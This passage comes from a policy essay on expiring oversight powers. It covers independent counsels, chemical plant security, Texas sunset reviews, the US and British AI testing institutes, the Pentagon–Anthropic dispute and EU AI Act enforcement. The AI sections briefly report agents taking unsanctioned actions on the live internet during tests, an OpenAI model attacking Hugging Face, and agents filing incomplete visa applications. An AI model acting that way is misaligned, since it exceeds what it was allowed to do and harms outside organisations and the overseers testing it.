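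An expiry date also helps legislators correct an agency that has drifted. If the agency that moved policy from 5 to 7 in the earlier model were about to lose its power, the House and Senate could refuse to renew that power unless the president accepted a return to 5. But the House, the Senate or the president could also use the deadline to demand something unrelated to the agency.

### The independent counsel law

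In 1973 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Congress responded in 1978 with a law allowing outside prosecutors, later called independent counsels, to investigate senior officials. Congress wanted to avoid the conflict of interest an attorney general faces when investigating colleagues or the president who appointed them. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

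The Congressional Research Service's *Special Counsel Investigations* describes how counsels were appointed. The attorney general had 30 days to decide whether an allegation was specific and came from a credible source, then up to 90 days for a preliminary investigation. Unless that investigation found that no further investigation was warranted, the attorney general had to ask a panel of three federal judges to appoint a counsel. The judges chose the counsel and defined what he or she could investigate.

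An independent counsel had all the Justice Department's powers to investigate and prosecute within that area. Apart from impeachment, only the attorney general could remove a counsel, and only for good cause, disability or another condition that substantially impaired the work.

Congress renewed the law in 1983 and 1987. The 20 investigations under it cost about $228.7 million by September 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978*. Five of them accounted for 88% of the total.

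| Lead counsel | Subject | Years from appointment to final report | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | Secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels (Iran-Contra) | 6.6 | $47.9 million | Charges against 14 people, six of whom President George H. W. Bush pardoned |
| Adams, then Thompson | Favouritism in housing grants under Housing Secretary Samuel Pierce | 8.7 | $29.4 million | 11 guilty pleas and 6 convictions, but no charges against Pierce |
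| Starr, then Ray and Thomas | President Clinton's Whitewater land dealings and other matters | 7.6 | $73.6 million | 14 guilty pleas and 3 convictions, but no charges against the Clintons |
| Smaltz | Gifts to Agriculture Secretary Mike Espy | 6.4 | $25.2 million | Several convictions, but a jury acquitted Espy |
| Barrett | False statements by Housing Secretary Henry Cisneros | 9.2 | $24.4 million | Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a $10,000 fine |

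Twelve of the 20 investigations led to no indictments, and only two of the officials named as their main subjects had a conviction or guilty plea that stood. That does not prove the law failed, because clearing an innocent official is also useful. In 1984 Jacob Stein spent $312,000 and less than six months investigating Edwin Meese, President Reagan's nominee for attorney general, and found no basis for charging him. The public had more reason to trust that finding than one from the department Meese was about to lead.

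The long investigations are harder to defend. An ordinary prosecutor has to drop weak cases to make time for stronger ones, but an independent counsel had no other work. An investigation's scope could also grow. Kenneth Starr began with the Clintons' finances in Arkansas, and by 1998 his investigation had expanded four times to include the firing of White House travel staff, the misuse of FBI files, an official's testimony to Congress and the Monica Lewinsky affair.

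### Lapse, revival and expiry

The law first lapsed on 15 December 1992. Lawrence Walsh had spent six years investigating officials of two Republican administrations, and Republicans in the Senate blocked renewal for 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). They were in the minority, but because the law expired automatically, they only had to prevent a vote.

Republicans became more interested in independent counsels once the allegations concerned a Democratic president. While the independent counsel law was lapsed, Attorney General Janet Reno used her own authority to appoint Robert Fiske to investigate Whitewater, with nearly the same powers as an independent counsel. Congress revived the law in June 1994, with Clinton's support, and five weeks later the panel of judges that appointed independent counsels replaced Fiske with Kenneth Starr. Clinton and his administration then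 faced seven investigations.

The Congressional Budget Office had predicted that reviving the independent counsel law would cost about $2 million a year. By September 1997, five investigations had cost more than $53 million, according to PBS's *Independent Counsel Expenditures to September 30, 1997*. That is about $16 million a year, eight times the forecast.

By 1999 independent counsels had investigated officials of both parties. The Los Angeles Times' *Independent Counsel Law Faces Reform* described almost universal disdain for the law in Congress, where critics thought the investigations took too long, cost too much and caused too much political anger. Reno urged Congress to let the law expire. The newspaper's *Starr Urges Scrapping Independent Counsel Act* reported that Starr did too, calling it "structurally unsound".

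Several Republican senators distrusted Reno, who had refused to seek a counsel to investigate Democratic fundraising in the 1996 election, and did not want to leave such decisions to her. Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, wanted to keep the law but strictly limit the length, cost and scope of investigations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reno Criticizes Independent Counsel Law*. Senator Fred Thompson, a Republican, proposed putting outside prosecutors back under the Justice Department's control (the Federalist Society's *The Independent Counsel*).

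The law expired on 30 June 1999 without Congress having to agree on a remedy. If it had been permanent, the disagreement could have kept it in force for years. Counsels already at work could finish, and David Barrett filed his final report on Cisneros in 2004.

The replacement resembled Thompson's plan. In July 1999 the Justice Department issued regulations for "special counsels". The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002) compares these regulations with the old law.

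| | Independent counsel | Special counsel under the 1999 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the counsel | Three judges | Attorney general |
| Who defines the investigation | Three judges | Attorney general |
| Can the attorney general overrule the counsel's decisions? | Generally not | Yes |
| Grounds for removal | Good cause or incapacity | Misconduct, neglect of duty, conflict of interest or other good cause, including breaking department policy |

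This counts as a reversal because the judges' power to appoint prosecutors under the law ended. The change was easy to make because the Justice Department already had prosecutors and the authority to hire more. But the original conflict of interest returned, since an attorney general could again control an investigation of the president. The new arrangement is only administrative, so a later attorney general can change it.

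### The chemical plant security programme

The opposite happened with the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a security programme that Congress had extended four times with support from both parties. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each of these had to write a security plan, admit inspectors and check people with access to restricted areas against the government's terrorist watchlist.

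In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for a two-year extension. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but Axios (2023) reported that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Senate left for its summer break, and the programme's authority expired.

Paul said the rules favoured big companies that could afford compliance staff, and that other agencies already did similar work, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reported that he also argued companies had to insure their plants before the programme existed. His first argument might explain why large firms wanted the rules renewed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the main business lobby, urged the Senate to pass the extension. The insurance argument is weaker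 because an insurer cannot check a worker's name against the watchlist, even though it can demand a stronger fence.

The day before the deadline, a senator who supported the extension complained in the Senate that an unrelated bill about how Congress works was holding the extension up (Vote Smart). Paul's objections to the programme may have been sincere, but the deadline would have given him the same leverage either way.

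CISA cancelled its inspections at once. It had been conducting about 160 a month, and more than a third found security gaps, according to HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, an article written from inside the agency. At that rate, it would have conducted about 5,900 inspections between the lapse and September 2026, and roughly 2,000 would have found gaps. Companies may have found some of those gaps themselves, but they no longer had to fix them.

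Checks against the watchlist also stopped. CISA had been continuously vetting about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list over the programme's life, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. The checks cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly $1 per person. Even one person with access to the wrong chemicals could do enormous damage.

Neither figure measures how much safer the programme made people. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse had affected the industry's security, and GAO could not use the old inspection data because CISA no longer kept it in a reliable form. Still, Congress had not found that the programme was failing, and the House had voted almost unanimously to keep it.

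Security experts expected Congress to restore the programme that autumn, but it had not done so by late 2026. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes this largely to Paul, but he is only part of the explanation, because one senator can prevent quick passage but cannot stop a determined majority forever. Senate leaders could have spent time on a full debate or added the renewal to a larger bill. The programme had very wide support, but evidently few senators considered it urgent.

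GAO recommended a voluntary vetting scheme, which would restore one part of the programme. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

### What Texas's reviews have ended

Texas has used expiry dates since 1977 to force regular reviews of its agencies. An agency closes on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. Before the deadline, the agency evaluates itself, and independent staff assess whether the state still needs it, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds hearings and makes recommendations.

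In 603 reviews, Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 while transferring or merging their work, according to the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. If each abolition came from a separate review, 7% of reviews led to outright abolition and 9% to abolition with a transfer or merger.

A 7% chance of outright abolition over 12 years is about 0.6% a year. That is no higher than the rough estimate of a little under 1% a year for US federal agencies ending without a successor, although most federal agencies have no expiry date. The comparison is loose, partly because Texas also reviews bodies that the process cannot abolish. According to the commission's *Compliance Report* (2025), these made up nine of the 12 bodies under review in 2024–25. If half of all 603 reviews had concerned such bodies, the abolition rate for the rest would be 14%, or about 1.2% a year.

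Counting agencies also leaves out the powers they lose. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the process ended 68 types of licence, registration and permit for low-risk work such as training guard dogs. More than 100,000 people and businesses held them. An agency's work can also continue after the agency is abolished. Texas abolished its Lottery Commission in 2025 by declining to renew it, but another department took over the lottery.

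The commission says that 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law, and that its work has returned $17 for every dollar spent. It has an interest in reporting a high return, and some of the changes might have happened without a deadline. Still, the record suggests that expiry dates more often lead legislatures to change an agency than to close it.

### Routine renewals, lobbying and lost staff

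A legislature can defeat the purpose of expiry dates by renewing many powers at once. In September 2026 President Trump signed a temporary spending law that also extended various expiring programmes, some only until 11 December. One was the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under a law on toxic chemicals. Both chambers had held hearings on changes to that law, but with elections approaching, Congress extended the fee power and postponed the changes (the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026)).

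Deadlines also give lobbyists a bill that legislators need to pass. An industry that would struggle to get its own bill passed can ask for an extra clause in this one. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favours smaller government, complains that special interests use Texas's renewal bills to expand agencies. It wants to remove the pressure to pass these bills and have the commission concentrate on abolishing agencies.

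Staff may leave if they do not know whether their jobs will survive the next deadline. After the chemical programme lapsed, about 100 inspectors moved to voluntary work with companies, and their union did not know whether all of them would keep their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. The president's 2026 budget later proposed cutting 178 full-time posts and $40 million because the programme had ended, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported.

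CISA retained expertise for a time after the programme lapsed. In September 2024, 14 months after the lapse, it still had 214 people working on chemical security. A year later, after government-wide staff cuts in 2025, it had 52 in active service. Companies told GAO that they had lost contacts who knew their plants and no longer knew whom to call. Rebuilding the inspectorate would take much longer than a vote in Congress to restore the legal authority.

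### When an expiry date is a good test

Suppose 100 oversight powers reach their expiry dates and 20 of them are failing. A legislature that renews them all in one bill keeps all 20 failing powers. If five powers lapse because of objections unrelated to performance, on average one will be failing and four will be useful. If reviewers correctly identify 70% of the failing powers and mistake 5% of the useful ones for failing, a legislature that follows their advice will end 14 failing powers and four useful ones.

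The value of an expiry date therefore depends on how well lawmakers decide whether to renew the power. By 1999 Congress had 20 years of experience with independent counsels and had been receiving audits of the counsels' spending every six months. Both parties knew what it was like to be investigated, and the Justice Department could take over the work. It also helped that investigations already under way could continue, so Congress could end the power without abandoning them.

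Even then, the law's expiry reflected more than its performance. Congress already knew in 1992 how long and expensive Walsh's investigation had become, yet it revived the law 18 months later, when a president from the other party was in trouble over Whitewater. Without Whitewater, Congress might never have revived it.

The chemical programme's renewal depended instead on whether any senator would object at a busy time. An expiry date works badly under these conditions, especially when nobody else can do the work. Congress could keep the benefit of a deadline by guaranteeing a vote in both chambers before a power expires. Paul could then have voted against the chemical programme without blocking its renewal on his own.

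## The American and British AI testing institutes

Companies could legally turn away the government's chemical inspectors once the programme's authority expired. AI developers have always been able to refuse the American and British government institutes that test advanced AI models, because neither institute has a legal right to test anything. Both governments can also reorganise their institutes without passing a law. The US government did so repeatedly in 2026, without any public finding that the institute's tests were poor.

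### What the institutes do

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre was first called the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The centre's scientists test models before and after release. For example, they study whether someone could use a model to help develop chemical or biological weapons, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and users sometimes get around refusals. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models,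 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be classified.

The British AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work. The two institutes have agreed to share research and testing.

No US statute sets out the American centre's duties, and no Act of Parliament created the British institute. Neither can make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the US government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. A developer that disliked one set of results could refuse the next test. The institutes therefore need continuing consent from both their governments and the companies they test. The FAA is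 in a much stronger position because Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate.

| | US centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the US number |
| Footing | Administrative | Administrative |
| Power to compel tests | None | None |
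| Recent public results | No published assessments since June 2026 | Several vulnerabilities listed in developers' own reports |

The British budget figure is an estimate based on two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer includes the loan, which brings the American total to about $15 million. It says the British institute has almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million. By Transformer's figures, the British institute has less than twice as much money per employee as the US centre.

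OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. The British institute probably does find more, given that it is larger. But the US centre may have reported faults privately, and a company's public report would omit anything from a classified test.

The British institute also seems to have more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Such connections can give an institute authority without formal power, but they may disappear when one person changes jobs.

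In July 2026 the institute ran tests in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. An institute exists partly to discover such behaviour, but it is also supposed to control the systems it tests, so an incident like this can count both for and against it. The budget estimates show no large change in its funding afterwards. Transformer's figure dates from the middle of the year and ABC News' from November, and rounding could explain the difference. The institute's access to models is less secure than its funding, because a developer worried about what its agents might do during a test could withdraw them without any minister's agreement.

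### A new name and a four-day director

President Biden's administration founded the US centre in 2023, the year he signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal that order, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the centre's name but let it continue testing. The name change looks political, since it followed a change of president and the government did not link it to any fault in the centre's work. The centre survived even though a change of party makes an agency's abolition more likely.

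NIST expanded the role of a related body that had less to show than the centre, a consortium the Biden administration had set up alongside it to gather advice from companies and universities. The consortium grew to about 280 members, but NIST had published no record of its meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name too, broadened its goals and invited more organisations to join.

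The White House intervened more directly in April 2026. It removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, too soon for anyone to have judged his performance. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

His successor was Chris Fall, who had worked in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term. In May the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. These replaced earlier agreements and reflected instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the centre as the industry's main contact in the government for such testing. The government would be unlikely to have given it that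 role if it thought the tests were bad. But later in May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements, without explaining why.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre kept testing, but its role narrowed and it lost one of its few ways to put pressure on a developer, since a company might lose customers over a bad public report. A private report does the company no harm unless somebody acts on it. The ban also prevents outsiders from judging whether the centre does good work. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre that the Associated Press sent in November.

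The centre's findings also seem to have had little effect inside the government. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic's models went offline for a time. The centre had apparently tested one of them days earlier. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the centre's evaluations mattered little. Expertise gives an agent real authority only if the people with the right to decide want to use it.

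Fall resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. It gave the main decisions to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The director sets a classified standard and decides which models meet it. Those models are called "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it early to a group of companies called "trusted partners".

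The order created a new power to decide which models the government should review, and gave it to the NSA rather than the centre, which had never made that decision. The choice is reasonable, because the NSA specialises in computer intrusion and publishing the details of the tests could help hackers. The administration could have made it even if it thought the centre did excellent work. Secrecy alone is a weaker explanation, since the centre's May agreements already allowed classified testing. The administration may also have trusted an intelligence agency more than an institute founded under Biden, but there is less evidence of a political motive here than in the removal of Burns.

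The NSA's director now both writes the standard and judges whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with technical expertise can catch mistakes. Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and it completes 48. Chance could easily move the score by five tasks, so the same model might have reached 50 on another attempt. An official who controls both the threshold and the verdict could decide such a case either way, and nobody outside the government would know.

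The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that the agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but the research centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the administration had finished the testing framework by its deadline. Developers can still decline to take part. A company with a dangerous model may have the most to lose from a test, because the result could delay its release, so a voluntary system may miss the models that most need testing.

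### The White House moves closer

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. The order does not apply to statutes, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The centre could change its name for a second time in two years because no statute contained the old name.

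The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. When it started work, it told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Clayton said that the Force was considering compulsory reporting, and that the public wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). He gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems.

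For now the Force is building on a voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls, outside audits and other checks, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a review by a committee of each company's board by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will pay their own auditors, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

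The White House was also taking closer control of the centre. It planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report in The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Of the reasons officials gave for changes at the centre, this comes closest to a complaint about performance, but it concerns coordination within the government, not the quality of the tests.

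By November, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. As long as the centre publishes nothing, the public would see a larger budget but not a suppressed finding.

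### A bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient. He offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise the annual amount to $100 million, slightly more than the British institute's estimated budget. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

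The centre's supporters gained a new argument in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Obernolte told a hearing that the attack underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources, in part because private companies pay testing experts much more than the government does. Only weeks earlier, the administration had stopped the centre from publishing, so it apparently objected to public reports and not to the testing itself.

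The centre's budget had not changed in three fiscal years, while developers had released far more capable models. If its tests have become less thorough, the people who set its budget are partly responsible.

A statute would protect the centre's existence better than its independence. Agencies created by statute tend to last longer, but the head of GSA began breaking up its computer office while the statute supporting that office was still in force. A law that only named the centre and described its tasks would not stop a president from removing another director after four days, or from keeping the centre's findings secret. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish would address those problems more directly.

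The bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that some legislators have discussed giving it to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. A department with fewer ties to industry might defend awkward findings more firmly. But a move could unsettle a small, sought-after staff, and developers might be less willing to share unreleased models with a department that builds weapons.

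If the bill has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the bill could survive the change of majority, although the new leaders may prefer one of the federal proposals that would require reviews or audits.

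### AI purchases and the centre's tests

Governments can put more pressure on AI companies as customers than as testers, because a company that refuses a customer's conditions loses the sale. Suppose a test would cost a developer $2 million in staff time and delays. The developer would have little reason to volunteer, but it would take the test if federal agencies bought only tested models and it expected to make a $10 million profit from selling to them.

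The US centre took a small step in this direction in March 2026, when it agreed to help GSA evaluate AI tools (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). The centre will supply USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI tools, with methods for judging a system's security, reliability and usefulness for particular tasks. It will also help develop guidelines for assessing systems before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. The agreement covers advice and methods, so a developer that refuses the centre's own tests can still sell to the government.

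The centre also has a possible rival within its own department. In July the Commerce Department said its new National AI Center in San Francisco would help AI companies work with federal agencies and could serve as an "evaluative office" in partnership with GSA, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. The San Francisco office opened to promote exports of American AI, so if it also judged products for federal buyers, it would be assessing companies it was trying to help sell abroad.

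### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has used its purchasing power far more aggressively, in a dispute over how it may use Anthropic's model Claude. It began using Claude in March 2025, and in September it demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

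In early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. Anthropic had held a $200 million Pentagon contract and had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

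| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Struck down in August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, in September 2026 |
| Status in late November | No longer in force | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

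The California court found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge also called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

The appeals court ruled under a broader definition, which covers anyone who might manipulate how a product works. It held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends on the company's actions, not its motives, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling covers only work for the Pentagon, so it does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

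The evidence of a risk was fairly thin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

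Poor performance doesn't explain the ban well. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If they did, the Pentagon had a good reason to buy from someone else, but less reason to stop contractors from using Claude for tasks the terms allowed.

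OpenAI also restricts military use, yet it still works with the Pentagon. It says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its terms may leave the military more freedom than Anthropic's did, but the similarity between their restrictions strengthens the suspicion that Anthropic's public criticism contributed to the Pentagon's different treatment of the company.

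Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the designation was still in force two days later (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). Anthropic estimates that the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business.

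If the courts leave the designation in place, Congress could narrow the statute, but Trump could veto the change. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. Overriding a veto with every member present would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The Pentagon's broad reading of the law could survive even if majorities in both chambers opposed it, as in the earlier model with three veto players.

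### What measurable failure would look like

A testing institute exists to find dangerous abilities and faults in AI models early enough for someone to act. The number of evaluations it completes is a poor measure of how well it does this, because 40 careless tests count the same as 40 careful ones. Other measures would be more informative, though the institute does not fully control all of them.

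| Measure | Sign of failure | Who else could be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers release powerful models that the institute has not tested | Developers that refuse access |
| Speed | Results arrive after the model's release | Developers that supply the model late |
| Detection | The institute misses faults that others then find | Developers that supply a different version from the one they release |
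| Accuracy | It reports dangers that further tests do not confirm | Few others |
| Control | A system under test affects outside computers | Developers or contractors that helped set up the test |
| Effect | Serious faults remain after the institute reports them | Developers and the rest of the government |

Detection is the most important of these. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how many faults a model has. A developer or another agency could plant known faults in a model and count how many the institute finds. If it found 12 of 20, it would have caught 60%, but with so few faults its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones, or the institute might become good at finding only planted ones.

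Two institutes that test the same model separately can also check each other. Suppose the British institute finds 12 serious faults and the US centre finds 8, of which 6 are on both lists. The US centre has found half of the faults that the British institute found. If it has also found half of all the faults, there are about 16 in total. Together the institutes have found 14, so about two are still undiscovered. The true number would be higher if some faults were hard for both to find, which is likely when they use similar methods.

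The two institutes already have an agreement to share tests, so they could make this comparison without new legal powers. But they would have to work separately and exchange results only at the end. This would lose much of the benefit of cooperation, which comes from sharing methods early. They could test a few models separately each year and cooperate fully on the rest.

An institute could publish how many models it had tested, how many serious faults it had reported and how many of those developers had fixed, while keeping secret the technical details that could help someone misuse a model. If the administration will not allow even that, Congress could have its auditor, the GAO, read the US centre's assessments in confidence, as the GAO already does with classified weapons programmes.

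## AI oversight powers written into law

The American and British institutes can test a model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a legal right to demand access since August 2026 and can fine developers that refuse. In September California passed a law that lets the state designate private AI auditors, and several bills in the US Congress would require audits or government reviews. A failing overseer could lose its power under any of these designs, but some would make removing that power much easier than others.

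### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes enforcement powers that grow more severe at each step.

| Step | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand technical documents and summaries of training data | To check whether a developer is meeting its duties |
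| Evaluate the model | Test it or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary | When the information is insufficient, or a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk |
| Order measures | Require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a developer breaks the rules |

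A penalty of three per cent of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, while the legal maximum in the FAA's 2025 case against Boeing was $3.1 million.

The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. But under the Act, every reference to the Office means the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* notes, so the Commission could dissolve the Office and keep all of these powers.

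The EU would have to amend the AI Act to take these powers away from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would both have to agree, and they could vote only on a proposal from the Commission. They can ask for a proposal but cannot require one, so the Commission can prevent a vote on removing its own powers.

Suppose the strictness of enforcement runs from 0 to 10. Parliament wants 4, the Council wants 5, and the Commission wants 7 and enforces at 7. Parliament and the Council would both prefer 5 to 7, but the Commission has no reason to propose a law that lowers it. If the Commission instead wanted lax enforcement, at 2, the other two could not pass a stricter law without its proposal. They could put pressure on its budget, and Parliament could dismiss the whole Commission, but dismissal would be a drastic response to poor supervision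 of AI models.

The European Commission also provides much of the official evidence about its own performance. *Article 112*, the Act's original review clause, requires it to report by August 2028 on how well the AI Office works and whether it needs more powers and resources. By August 2029 the Commission must assess whether a separate EU agency should take over some of the enforcement, and by August 2031 it must review enforcement again. No powers expire on these dates. The 2028 review is also one-sided, since the Commission must consider whether to strengthen the Office but not whether to reduce its powers or resources. An outside body such as the European Court of Auditors could provide a more independent assessment.

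### What the 2026 amendments show

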